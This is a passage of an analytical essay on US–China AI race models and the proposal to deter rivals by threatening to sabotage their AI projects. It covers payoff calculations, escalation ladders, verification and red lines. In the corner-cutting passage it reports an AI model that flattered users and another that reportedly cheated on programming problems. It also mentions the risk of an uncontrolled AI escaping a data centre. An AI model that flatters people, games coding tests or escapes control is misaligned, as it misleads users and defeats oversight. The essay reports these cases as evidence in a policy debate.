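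Tan's result depends on the strong assumptions that the winner takes almost everything and that waiting does nothing to reduce the risk the rival creates. James Fearon argues that a nuclear-armed state can survive falling behind in AI, which undermines the first assumption because second place would then be far from worthless. Tan's result may still describe how leaders would behave if they believed the winner would take almost everything.

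Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from much the same belief and reach the opposite conclusion. They grant, for the sake of argument, that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and care most about survival. If so, a rival would have good reason to attack the project before it finished. An AI able to overpower a superpower's armed forces would also be a mortal threat to its makers if they lost control of it. It would have to improve very fast to give a decisive advantage, which leaves little time to develop controls. Even if the controls worked, a handful of people would hold power at home that no court or legislature could check.

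States that understood all this would prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone, so the race would be an assurance game, or what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 each if both race and 0 for holding back alone. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, which is why Katzke and Futerman think that checks on a treaty need not be perfect. But this conclusion depends heavily on the payoff for mutual restraint. If it were 3 instead of 10, the chance would have to be more than 50%.

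One of their own examples shows how fear of a rival can outweigh even a risk to humanity. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if America does not, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead, and would hold back only if it put the chance of a Chinese project below 10%. A leader who trusts his own engineers will be even harder to persuade to hold back, because he will put the risk of losing control near zero.

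Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute a different assumption, that a country's choice has no effect on its rival's. They accept that racing may be justified if the rival is certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible, partly because one country's racing gives the other a reason to race. If the rival always copied the country's choice, the options in the worked example at 1% would be 40 and 4.5, and the tempting 89 would be unavailable. Labs keep some of their work secret, so the copying would be slow and imperfect, but a big national programme would be hard to hide.

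They also report the best arguments for speed. AGI might cure diseases and raise living standards, so delay could postpone those benefits. Safety researchers may learn more from powerful systems than from weak ones, in which case slowing AI down would slow safety research too. Both arguments make speed more attractive even without a rival, and neither appears in the simple games.

### More rivals and better information

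*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams. Each team draws a random capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, and the probability of disaster is 1 minus that team's safety level. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

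Capability ranges from 0 to a maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race and neglecting safety gains a team little. Setting e to 1 and μ to 2 in their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

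Extra rivals raise the risk because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. With five teams, each wins less often, so its own safety cuts are less likely to harm it, while the benefit of cutting is about the same. But if each team knows only its own capability and μ is as high as 10, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams then take risks, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

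Better information also makes the race more dangerous in these examples. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. It therefore cuts safety to stay in front when a rival is close behind, and can be careful when its lead is long. Dario Amodei relies on the same idea when he argues for slowing down only within the lead over China.

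Reducing enmity makes disaster less likely. With five teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, halving enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. When enmity and μ are both low, publishing every team's capability can also be safer than letting each team know only its own.

The percentages are not forecasts. Setting e to 1 makes human extinction no worse for a team than second place, which makes the teams reckless. Teams are also no longer completely ignorant of their rivals' capabilities, because labs publish benchmark scores. But the model suggests that learning how close a rival is can make a leader hurry, whereas learning that a rival is holding back, as in an assurance game, makes it safe to hold back too.

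### Playing again, or sabotaging the rival

Governments can revise their AI policies every year, and this repetition sometimes makes cooperation possible, because a country that races today might face retaliation later. But if both countries know which round is the last, the threat fails, because nobody can punish racing in that round. Both will race in it, so they have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

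Abraham and colleagues therefore assume that AGI might arrive in any round and end the game. Until then, each country collects ordinary returns from gradual progress. Suppose both agree to hold back, but will race from then on if either cheats. The agreement can last if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and the ordinary returns are higher under mutual restraint than under mutual racing. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each round, the countries can expect 19 rounds of ordinary returns first. At 50% they can expect only one, so the threat of losing later returns does little to deter cheating. Restraint is thus easier to arrange while AGI still seems far away.

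Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models a game in which the United States and China can also sabotage each other. Mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but if they play only once, the dominant equilibrium is for both to choose sabotage. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction hope the threat of sabotage will restrain states, but in Root's game the states carry it out.

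Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each strengthens the incentive to compete. His result for repeated play conflicts with the hope that Abraham and colleagues draw from it, so repetition alone does not guarantee restraint. Root finds that conditions for cooperation could appear when he includes dangers that accumulate, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of the technology. The RAND report also concludes that a large enough shared danger can make restraint possible.

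### Would a faster race be safer?

In most of these games, the danger comes from speed, but the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues, in a collection written with colleagues, that going slowly can be more dangerous. In the years before AGI arrives, governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got, what they intend or what they would fight to prevent. As in any security dilemma, they tend to assume the worst and may act on it. Shortening this period would leave fewer chances for a fatal misjudgement. Kreps compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

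Kreps also expects AGI to make misjudgements rarer once it exists. It might simulate the effects of a blockade or sanctions and warn leaders how an opponent would read a move. She argues for a fast race with moderate openness, in which governments can see one another's test results and the scale of their computing. She admits that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that discloses its progress while its rival hides its own may fall behind.

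Kreps's nuclear example does not fit the argument well. The dangerous years began when the bomb arrived, and relations became steadier only after both sides had time to build satellites, set up a hotline and learn from their crises. AGI could likewise begin a period of uncertainty rather than end one. She also assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, there is less of a wait to shorten.

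Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, replies in the same collection that speed causes corner-cutting. AI companies used to hold some models back for many months before release, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers between a few days and a few weeks. More practised testing explains part of the change, but Brundage doubts it explains all of it, because companies still release models with faults they knew of or could easily have found. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, and users reported that Anthropic's Claude Code cheated on programming problems. Security also lagged, and RAND researchers judged in 2024 that leading labs were years away from reliably keeping out the most capable state hackers.

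This evidence shows that the companies hurried more clearly than it shows why, since nobody can observe how they would have behaved without competitors. Their own rules are more direct evidence of the cause. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a safety policy that allowed it to relax safeguards if others did. Brundage also points out that Cold War stability took long diplomacy and years of thought, while the strategic position in AI could change within weeks.

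Whether Kreps or Brundage is right depends on how much speed adds to the yearly risk. Suppose the wait for AGI carries a 1% chance of disaster each year. Over 20 years the total is about 18%, and halving the wait reduces it to just under 10%. But if rushing raises the yearly chance to 3%, the total over ten years is 26%, which is worse than the slower wait. These numbers are invented too, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Brundage at least has examples of corner-cutting, whereas Kreps's argument depends on rivals staying open with each other while they race, which competition makes less likely.

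### The companies inside each player

Two-player models leave out a good deal, and Abraham and colleagues list many of the simplifications in theirs. Both countries value the prize equally and agree on the risks, and it is certain that exactly one will develop AGI. The model combines the payoffs from inventing AGI and from spreading it through the economy into a single number, although China may care more about spreading it. A country that comes second might also benefit from the leader's work. If second place were worth as much as first, there would be no reward for accelerating.

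The largest omission is competition within each "player". The RAND model assumes that governments guide the pace of development, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another for customers and staff, as DeepSeek and Moonshot do in China. If every Chinese lab stopped, an American lab that slowed down would still lose business to its American competitors. Brundage's examples of corner-cutting come from this commercial race. Kreps warns that companies' timetables can differ from their governments' and that a corporate misstep could set off a crisis that no government intended.

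Competing companies also make a government's promise of restraint harder to believe. Suppose a government could hold back each of its labs with 90% reliability, and failures were independent. With five labs, all would comply only 59% of the time. In the worked example at 6%, a rival needed to be at least 60% confident that the other side would hold back before restraint made sense, so it would race. Two governments that sincerely wanted to slow down could fail to do so because neither fully controlled its own labs.

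A company may also be willing to run greater risks than a government would, because its owners cannot lose more than they have invested. If a catastrophe were worth −100 to them instead of −1,000, and the other payoffs stayed the same, racing against a restrained competitor would be the better choice at any p below 30%. Founders and staff would suffer in a catastrophe like everyone else, and many say they take the danger seriously. But a lab that acted only for its shareholders would keep racing until the risk was more than five times the level at which its government would want to stop.

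## Deterrence by threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

A government that cannot trust its rival to limit its AI development may try to make it do so. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in March 2025, the government would threaten to disable the rival's AI project before it can produce superintelligence. Their wider strategy also includes preventing the uncontrolled spread of advanced chips and other AI capabilities, and staying competitive in AI.

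MAIM is both a forecast and a recommendation. The forecast is that powerful states will sabotage projects that threaten them, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which puts the case to a general audience, predicts that this will become "the default regime". The recommendation is that governments should accept the situation and agree on rules that make it less dangerous. Someone could believe the forecast and still think governments should try to escape the situation.

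### Why a rival would act, and how

Suppose an American project is close to superintelligence. Chinese leaders would fear both American dominance and an American loss of control, so they would have a strong reason to stop the project, and American promises to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure them. American leaders can foresee this, and if they expect China to sabotage the project before it succeeds, they have less reason to rush it. China would have the same reason for restraint if it were ahead.

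The threat also works only if the target is vulnerable. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), the Center for AI Safety's reply to critics, gives several reasons to think that AI projects are easy to disrupt. Frontier training requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they would be hard to put underground, out of reach of conventional weapons. Security at most labs is lax, so capable intelligence services can learn what the labs are doing. The best chips come through a fragile supply chain that a powerful state could block for months or years. Developers could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would slow their research.

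A state would begin with mild measures and go further only if they failed. In order of severity, the measures form an escalation ladder:

1. Espionage tells a state how far the rival project has got.
2. Covert sabotage slows the project without revealing who is responsible.
3. Overt cyberattacks disrupt it openly.
4. Physical attacks damage data centres or their power supply.
5. Wider hostilities threaten things the rival values outside AI.

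David Abecassis works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours a worldwide halt to frontier AI. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), Abecassis argues that climbing the escalation ladder slowly has two advantages. The target gets several chances to back down, and the attacker, who cannot know beforehand which measures will work, may find that a mild one is enough. He also notes that attacks on the AI project itself are deterrence by denial, while the top rung is deterrence by punishment.

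Hendrycks and Khoja, who support MAIM, want states to explain their escalation ladders before a crisis, discuss which activities they consider intolerable (above all an intelligence recursion), and avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that rivals panic. Rivals would also be able to check one another's work, for example by verifying where chips are and inspecting data centres with the help of AI. States would rely at first on their own spies and saboteurs, and later on verified agreements, with sabotage as the sanction for cheating.

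Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, observe that this kind of deterrence would require labs to keep out terrorists and criminals while remaining open enough for foreign governments to watch and sabotage them. No lab would choose this level of security for commercial reasons, and the best-equipped criminal groups may be nearly as capable as the weaker governments.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

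Nuclear deterrence is a threat to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM is a threat to disable a project before it can do harm. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They call this pre-emption, although the usual term is prevention.

Much of the early criticism compared MAIM with nuclear deterrence. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven things that make nuclear deterrence effective and judge that MAIM lacks four of them: a clear trigger, visibility, attribution and shared understanding. They are unsure whether it has the other three, which are the ability to retaliate after a first strike, retaliation that is very likely to succeed, and weapons that stay under their owners' control.

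Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong standard. They argue that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, so it does not need weapons that survive a first strike. It also does not require identifying the saboteur, since a state that expects its project to fail has less reason to pursue it. They add that nuclear deterrence has worked even though its assumptions often held only imperfectly.

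They are right about retaliation, but only partly right about attribution. A ruined project is a loss whoever ruined it. But a threat is supposed to let the target avoid harm by complying, and a government that does not know who attacked it cannot tell whose demands to meet or whether meeting them would end the attacks. Visibility matters more under MAIM than in the nuclear case, because a saboteur must judge from outside when an unfinished project has become dangerous. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge.

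The difference in timing also affects how leaders would behave in a crisis. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, Mazarr says that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War because it relies on both sides being ready to strike first. A president whose missile submarines are safe can wait for better information, but one whose AI project is exposed may want to finish it before the attack comes, in which case the threat of sabotage would speed up the race. That temptation is stronger if, as Mazarr suggests, superintelligence could then block the attack.

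Hendrycks and Khoja ask less of MAIM than nuclear deterrence has achieved. They want it to delay superintelligence, and the conflict superintelligence would cause, for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. MAIM might do that despite flaws that would be intolerable over several decades.

### When halting costs as much as being sabotaged

The main objection came six days after the paper, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). They argue that even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter a state. A state that halts its project loses it, just as it would if the sabotage succeeded, so it might as well continue and hope the sabotage fails.

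The argument is easy to put into algebra. Let G be what a state gains if its project succeeds, K the value of the project it already has, and R any further penalty that comes with sabotage. Let q be the chance that sabotage works. If the state halts, it is left with nothing, which counts as zero. If it continues, it has a 1 − q chance of ending up with G + K and a q chance of ending up with −R. It continues if

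(1 − q)(G + K) > qR.

When R is zero, the right-hand side is zero and the left-hand side is positive for any q below 1. The threat therefore deters an existing project only if sabotage is certain to work.

A further penalty, R, changes this. As an invented example, let G be 100, K be 20 and R be 60. The state continues if 120(1 − q) exceeds 60q, so the threat deters it once q is above two thirds. R could represent the harm from attacks on targets outside the AI project, from sanctions or from a wider conflict.

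Rehman and colleagues assume that a state that gives in loses its whole programme. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states should aim their threats at especially risky methods, such as an intelligence recursion, which would encourage a rival to use safer ones. If that works, a state that complies gives up G but keeps K. A state would then refuse to comply only if (1 − q)(G + K) − qR exceeds K, so q must be below G/(G + K + R). The table shows how likely sabotage must be to succeed for the threat to deter, still with G at 100 and K at 20.

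| Further penalty (R) | If complying means losing the project | If complying means keeping the existing project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never deters unless certain | Above 83% |
| 60 | Above 67% | Above 56% |
| 120 | Above 50% | Above 42% |
| 480 | Above 20% | Above 17% |

The difference is much larger when the existing business is valuable. If K is 200 instead of 20, and the state can keep it by complying, a threat with no further penalty deters the state once q is above one third. A country whose AI companies already earn a lot has more reason to avoid a gamble that could destroy them.

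This is the best answer to Rehman and colleagues, but it works only if the rival can tell a recursion from ordinary AI development. Abecassis doubts that it can, because a model that gets better at programming in general also gets better at AI research. The rival also has to believe that its other AI work will be safe if it complies, and an attacker that fears American AI in general might sabotage that work too.

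Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM would be useful against a state that refuses to stop. Preparing for sabotage would use up money that the state could have spent on research, and ignoring repeated warnings would reveal its hostile intentions. The first point is sound, though it describes slowing a rival rather than deterring it. The second is weak, because a government that protects its data centres after others have threatened them may have no hostile intentions. Treating its precautions as proof of aggression worsens the security dilemma.

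### Is sabotage reliable enough?

All these calculations depend on q, which critics think may be low. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state can rebuild destroyed data centres or move its training elsewhere, and that developers may learn to spread training over many sites. Abecassis adds that developers watch training runs closely. If an attack corrupts one, they can go back to an earlier saved version and lose only the work done since. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. AI hardware is also varied and belongs to several operators, so attacking all of it at once would be even harder.

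The facts about chips, buildings and lax security in Hendrycks and Khoja's reply show that a capable state could do a great deal of damage, but not that the damage would end a project that a superpower was determined to finish. The supply chain is the most promising target, because a state that cannot replace its chips cannot rebuild quickly. Chinese labs also use American chips, though, so Beijing could hurt its own developers by disrupting production.

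The ladder improves the odds somewhat, since a state can try more than once. If each attempt has a 40% chance of stopping a project and the attempts are independent, there is a 78% chance that at least one of three will succeed. But the defender would learn from each failed attempt, so the third would probably be less likely to work than the first.

Hendrycks and Khoja could also point out that a delay is sometimes enough. An attack that delayed the American labs by seven months would roughly erase their present lead if the Chinese labs kept working. A state that wants superintelligence mainly to have it first would then lose most of what it hoped to gain.

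But the victim can sabotage the attacker's project too. Abecassis describes tabletop exercises in which players act out a crisis between governments, and the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects covertly. Both sides kept developing AI, only more slowly, and he had not yet seen an exercise in which cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped it. If both lose the same amount of time, the leader keeps its lead. These exercises are the closest thing to a test that this kind of deterrence has had, but their results depend heavily on the rules and on what the players already believe, and Abecassis calls the sample limited.

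### Delay against dominance

Abecassis also objects that, even if sabotage worked fairly well, a delay looks like a small loss compared with the lasting dominance that MAIM's supporters expect the winner to gain. In the example, raising G from 100 to 10,000 while keeping K and R the same raises the required chance of successful sabotage from 67% to more than 99%.

A state could restore the balance by raising R, but that would mean threatening targets outside the rival's AI programme, such as its power grid or armed forces. Attacks on these would deter more than attacks on its data centres. But Abecassis thinks MAIM would then have to move from denial, which strategists often consider the more stable form of deterrence, to punishment, with a much higher risk of war.

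His one concession to MAIM is that governments are often more cautious than they would be if they simply maximised expected value. A leader might give up a project that will probably fail, even if the prize is large enough to justify the gamble on paper. But leaders who believe they are about to lose everything may take risks they would normally refuse.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer Abecassis and Rehman together, arguing that MAIM can be useful even when it does not stop a project. They also do not believe that a state would continue at all costs if it expected a robust response. This does not answer the objection, because states make the response robust by escalating towards the punishment that Abecassis warns about. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a rival ignores every warning, states could "justifiably consider sober next steps", but they do not say what those steps are. They concede elsewhere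 that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

### Whether the gap is wide enough to fight over

Sabotage makes sense only if the leader's success would leave everyone else far behind. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that it would, because China was only months behind, AI was advancing at a pace that others could adapt to, and China could very probably have stolen an American model if it wanted to. If a state expects to catch up by copying the leader's model, it has little reason to risk war by sabotaging the leader's project.

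Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion could turn a gap of months into an overwhelming one, and that most frontier companies plan to attempt one. They argue that governments cannot base their security on the hope that these companies are wrong. A defender of the paper, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, added that stealing a model can count as maiming the leader's project because it narrows the gap.

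The reply shows that a small gap today may not stay small, but not that the gap would be decisive against a nuclear-armed state. MAIM also works only if the recursion runs at the right speed. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's reassessment in light of the reply, notes that China may notice very fast progress too late to act, while slow progress may never give the United States a decisive lead. Delaney thinks a recursion lasting months to years would probably give China time to respond. This is plausible, but a crisis lasting months would be very different from one lasting years.

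Leaders must also believe in the danger firmly enough to act. Wildeford and Delaney suspect they may not, since influential people in both governments could doubt that superintelligence is possible or decisive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals and prepare attacks without needing a special theory of AI. That is persuasive for the less drastic measures, but bombing another nuclear power's data centres is a decision for heads of government, who would need to be far more certain of the danger.

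### The target can make threats too

Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem with threatening sabotage is that the target can deter it by threatening to retaliate. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, for example, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would have to weigh that risk before launching even a cyberattack on an American data centre, and a missile strike would be more dangerous.

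Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Chinese leaders see American dominance as a loss of 100 and think an attack has a 50% chance of preventing it. The attack is worth 50 to them before they consider how the United States might respond. If they see a major war as a loss of 1,000, a 5% chance of war cancels the benefit. But if they fear American dominance as much as war, they would accept up to a 50% chance of war.

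Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same American nuclear threat, but as proof that a vague warning can deter. They note that nobody has taken down the American power grid, even though Washington's exact threshold for retaliating is unknown. If the example is sound, it counts against MAIM as well as for it, since a threat that protects power stations could also protect data centres. Their essay has no direct answer to this problem.

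The attacks most likely to succeed are also the hardest to threaten believably. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney thinks China could set American AI back by years with a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would wreck electronics across a continent, but he ranks this as the measure China is least likely to take. A cyberattack would be less risky and perhaps deniable, but the victim would probably recover from it sooner.

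### Self-defence or coercion

Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. They argue that the state seeking total dominance is the unilateral and coercive one, and that its rivals are only trying to preserve a balance of power. They write that pursuing such dominance "can be considered an act of war". They accept that most governments do not yet see it that way, but expect opinion to change, as it did with mutual assured destruction, an idea that would have sounded absurd in 1930.

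A threat can be both coercive and defensive, so the two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is strong when the target is a government that openly seeks to dominate everyone else. But in a typical frontier project, a company is training a model it hopes to sell. A foreign government would have to infer a bid for dominance from work that looks much like product development, and if it was wrong, it would have attacked a business in peacetime.

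Both sides can also use their argument. Washington could describe its own project as protection against China and China's as a bid for dominance, and Beijing could say the reverse. If governments came to accept sabotage as self-defence, American labs would be the most obvious targets, because they are in the lead. Predicting that norms will change does not help to decide whether the change would be good.

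The second part of this dispute concerns stability. Rehman and colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government scrutinises the other's AI work with near-paranoid intensity and misreads what it sees. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are right that governments would be tempted to attack anyway. But under MAIM, states are also meant to leave their projects exposed, which preserves that temptation, and to declare that they are ready to attack, which gives their rivals more to fear. Clear rules and inspections might outweigh these effects, but if rivals never agree on them, MAIM would consist mostly of the threat of sabotage.

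### How much the threat might achieve

Delaney estimates a chance of about 25% that MAIM will slow AI by at least six months. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will take action against American projects, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The 25% is the product of these three probabilities.

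His definitions imply a higher probability for delay alone. He counts the second step as fulfilled only if Chinese attacks have already delayed American AI by six months, so the chance of such a delay is 70% of 60%, or 42%. The 25% is the chance that the United States also gives way. Both figures rest on one researcher's judgement, but if they are right, sabotage is more likely to cause a serious delay than to bring about the restraint MAIM is meant to produce.

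Barnett and Scher, who also work at MIRI, examine a similar scenario in which countries keep AI progress slow by threatening to sabotage one another. Compared with a world where private companies continue much as they do now, they rate the risk of losing control of AI as medium rather than high, but the risk of war as high rather than medium. They consider the arrangement stable only while states can monitor and disrupt one another's projects, as they probably can while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention "perhaps carefully crafted deterrence measures" among the alternatives to racing, after international cooperation. None of these authors expects sabotage alone to do more than buy time.

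Whether the extra time is worth the danger depends on judgements that MAIM cannot settle. Delaney compares a war that becomes nuclear, a long joint slowdown and an American victory in the race. Someone who thinks uncontrolled superintelligence would probably kill everyone may accept a considerable risk of war to delay it. Someone more confident that engineers can control it, or more worried about nuclear war, will want governments to stay off the escalation ladder altogether.

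Hendrycks and colleagues last revised their paper in April 2025. The main developments in 2026 came from people who had criticised it or wanted a different strategy. Mueller, who co-wrote the original RAND critique, published the "AGI Rideout" strategy with Frelinger in April. They propose making the American AI industry better able to withstand attack and preparing defences against new AI-enabled weapons, rather than trying to win the race or restrict its pace.

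Mazarr, another of the three, proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also improve its intelligence about the other, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and make its society harder to disrupt. He admits there is too little trust for promises alone to work. His plan relies more on the expectation that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so that an attack never seems necessary at any single moment.

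If Mazarr is right about the pace, MAIM prepares governments for an unlikely emergency and makes them more suspicious. If he is wrong and a recursion gives one country a sudden lead, promises of restraint may not last long. His plan and the Rideout strategy also do less than MAIM to stop a rival from building a system it cannot control, and an AI that escaped from someone else's data centre could endanger a country even if its own data centres were protected from sabotage.

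## Seeing what a rival is doing and agreeing limits

A government that threatens to sabotage a rival's dangerous AI projects has to recognise them before they succeed. If it instead promises to hold back its own labs, it will want to know whether its rival is doing the same. In both cases, it needs a fairly accurate picture of work inside guarded buildings in another country.

### What an outsider can see

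Large data centres are hard to hide. Satellites can photograph their substations, cooling plant and months of construction, and developers often have to apply publicly for permits and grid connections. Epoch AI uses this kind of evidence to estimate data centres' capacity. Analysts can roughly estimate the number of chips from a site's power capacity. If each advanced chip takes about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a 300-megawatt site can run about 200,000 of them. Company accounts and export licences show who bought chips, though smuggling and rented computing leave gaps in those records. Outsiders can also test any model that a lab publishes and, if its weights are open, examine its internals.

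Algorithms leave no such traces. A better training method may exist only in a few pages of code and in the heads of the people who wrote it. It is also hard to tell what a data centre is doing. Training a large model and serving customers load the chips differently, so someone with detailed power readings might distinguish them. But an intelligence recursion would consist largely of AI systems writing code, running experiments and reading the results, and much of that is the same kind of computing as answering customers' questions. If a lab moved 10,000 of its 200,000 chips from customers to automated research, the site would look the same in satellite images and use about as much electricity.

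Chinese labs release their best models sooner than American labs do, so American analysts can study something close to the current state of Chinese AI, while Beijing sees an older picture of American AI. Chinese spies may well provide a more current one. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, in his 2025 essay on MAIM for AI Frontiers, thinks that China can spy more easily because security at American labs is so lax. He also thinks that Chinese labs are harder to infiltrate and that the Chinese state faces fewer constraints in hunting for spies.

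### Arnold's two errors

Arnold argues that governments will observe one another badly and make two kinds of mistake. One is a false positive, which leads a state to attack a harmless project. American analysts might notice China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it was surging ahead and begin sabotage, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. The other is a false negative. American spies might fail to notice a powerful new model architecture, so Washington would do nothing until China already had superintelligence.

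He thinks Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely too heavily on compute, chips and data centres as signs of progress, when new algorithms, new architectures and more efficient use of data may matter as much. His main evidence is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that appeared in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with far less money and hardware than American labs used for their frontier models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

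The case supports him less than it seems to. DeepSeek had released a preview two months earlier, and in December 2024 it published a detailed paper on the model underneath R1, so the officials had missed public information. R1 also only roughly matched an OpenAI model that was already on sale. Nearly two years later, Chinese labs still trail, partly because they have too few chips, so counting chips remains a useful, if crude, guide.

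Arnold's point about speed is stronger. A breakthrough might take effect before a rival's intelligence service understands it, and leaders who know this will be tempted to act on the first bad sign. They would also have to watch a dozen or more American labs, or their Chinese counterparts, some of them spread over several sites. Spying harder creates another problem, because a stolen file that shows how far a rival has got may also help the thief's labs catch up. The rival can't tell why the file was stolen and will probably assume it was to help those labs.

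Arnold notes that a state under threat of sabotage also has reason to spread false information that understates its progress. Its companies, however, have reason to overstate theirs to attract investors. An analyst could therefore receive conflicting accounts of the same project from the state and the company.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Arnold, as they did to Rehman and colleagues, that the danger comes from the race itself. They add that the transparency they recommend would reduce that danger.

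### Why most alarms would be false

Even good intelligence produces mostly false alarms if dangerous projects are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government watches 200 large foreign AI projects, two of which are dangerous. Its analysts have an indicator that flags 90% of dangerous projects and only 10% of harmless ones. On average it will flag 1.8 of the two dangerous projects and 19.8 of the 198 harmless ones, so only one alarm in 12 is correct. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

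P(dangerous, given an alarm) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8%.

The result depends heavily on how common dangerous projects were to begin with.

| Share of projects that are dangerous | Chance that an alarm is correct |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 50% | 90% |

Nobody has good evidence for the figures in the left-hand column. An adviser who thinks half of all Chinese frontier projects are bids for dominance will treat an alarm as near-proof, while a colleague who puts the share at one in a hundred will dismiss it as a false alarm, even though they agree on everything in the satellite photographs.

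More evidence helps if it is independent. A second alarm from an equally good indicator would raise the probability from 8% to 45%, and a third would raise it to 88%. But satellite photographs, electricity use and chip purchases are not independent, since all three would trigger alarms together if China really were building Arnold's cloud service. The analysts could also set a stricter standard. If the indicator flagged only 1% of harmless projects but missed half of the dangerous ones, about a third of its alarms would be correct.

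A government that understood all this might still attack. Suppose it counts an attack on a harmless project as a loss of 1 and a missed dangerous project as a loss of 20, and expects any attack to work. If an alarm has a one-in-12 chance of being correct, the expected loss is 0.92 from attacking and 1.67 from waiting. The government therefore attacks, knowing that 11 times out of 12 it will hit something harmless. Better training for analysts won't fix this, because they have made no error. To hold back, the government would need either better evidence or less fear of missing a dangerous project.

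### The recursion as a red line

A red line is a stated or understood threshold whose crossing would bring a response. It shows a rival what to avoid. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as the red line. They write that if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were engineering the next generation of AI fully autonomously, disruption "would clearly be warranted".

David Abecassis objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving the rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections it takes months to years. They add that the same inspections could support an earlier line, with a wider margin, if the original turned out to be too close to superintelligence.

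The line is useful only if it leaves a government enough time to act before a recursion ends. If the government needs two months to detect a recursion, one month to decide what to do and one month to carry out an attack, the recursion must last longer than four months. An earlier line gives more time but also forbids more of labs' everyday work.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a line doesn't have to be exact. They cite the vague American threat of nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks on the power grid, and the law, which constrains people with words like "reasonable". They consider tax law, which avoids such words, particularly fragile. They accept that "AGI" would be too vague a threshold, but say governments could start with a somewhat ambiguous line and clarify it in talks. If talks failed, an early and limited act of sabotage would show that the rival had gone too far.

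People can live with a vague legal term like "reasonable" because judges have applied it to thousands of cases and anyone who disagrees can appeal. No court would rule on what counts as a recursion, and the first decision on what the line meant might be an attack. The power grid is also a poor comparison. Governments don't black out foreign countries in the normal course of business, so they lose nothing by staying well clear of that line. Labs gain from moving towards a vague limit on automating research, because each extra step makes them more productive.

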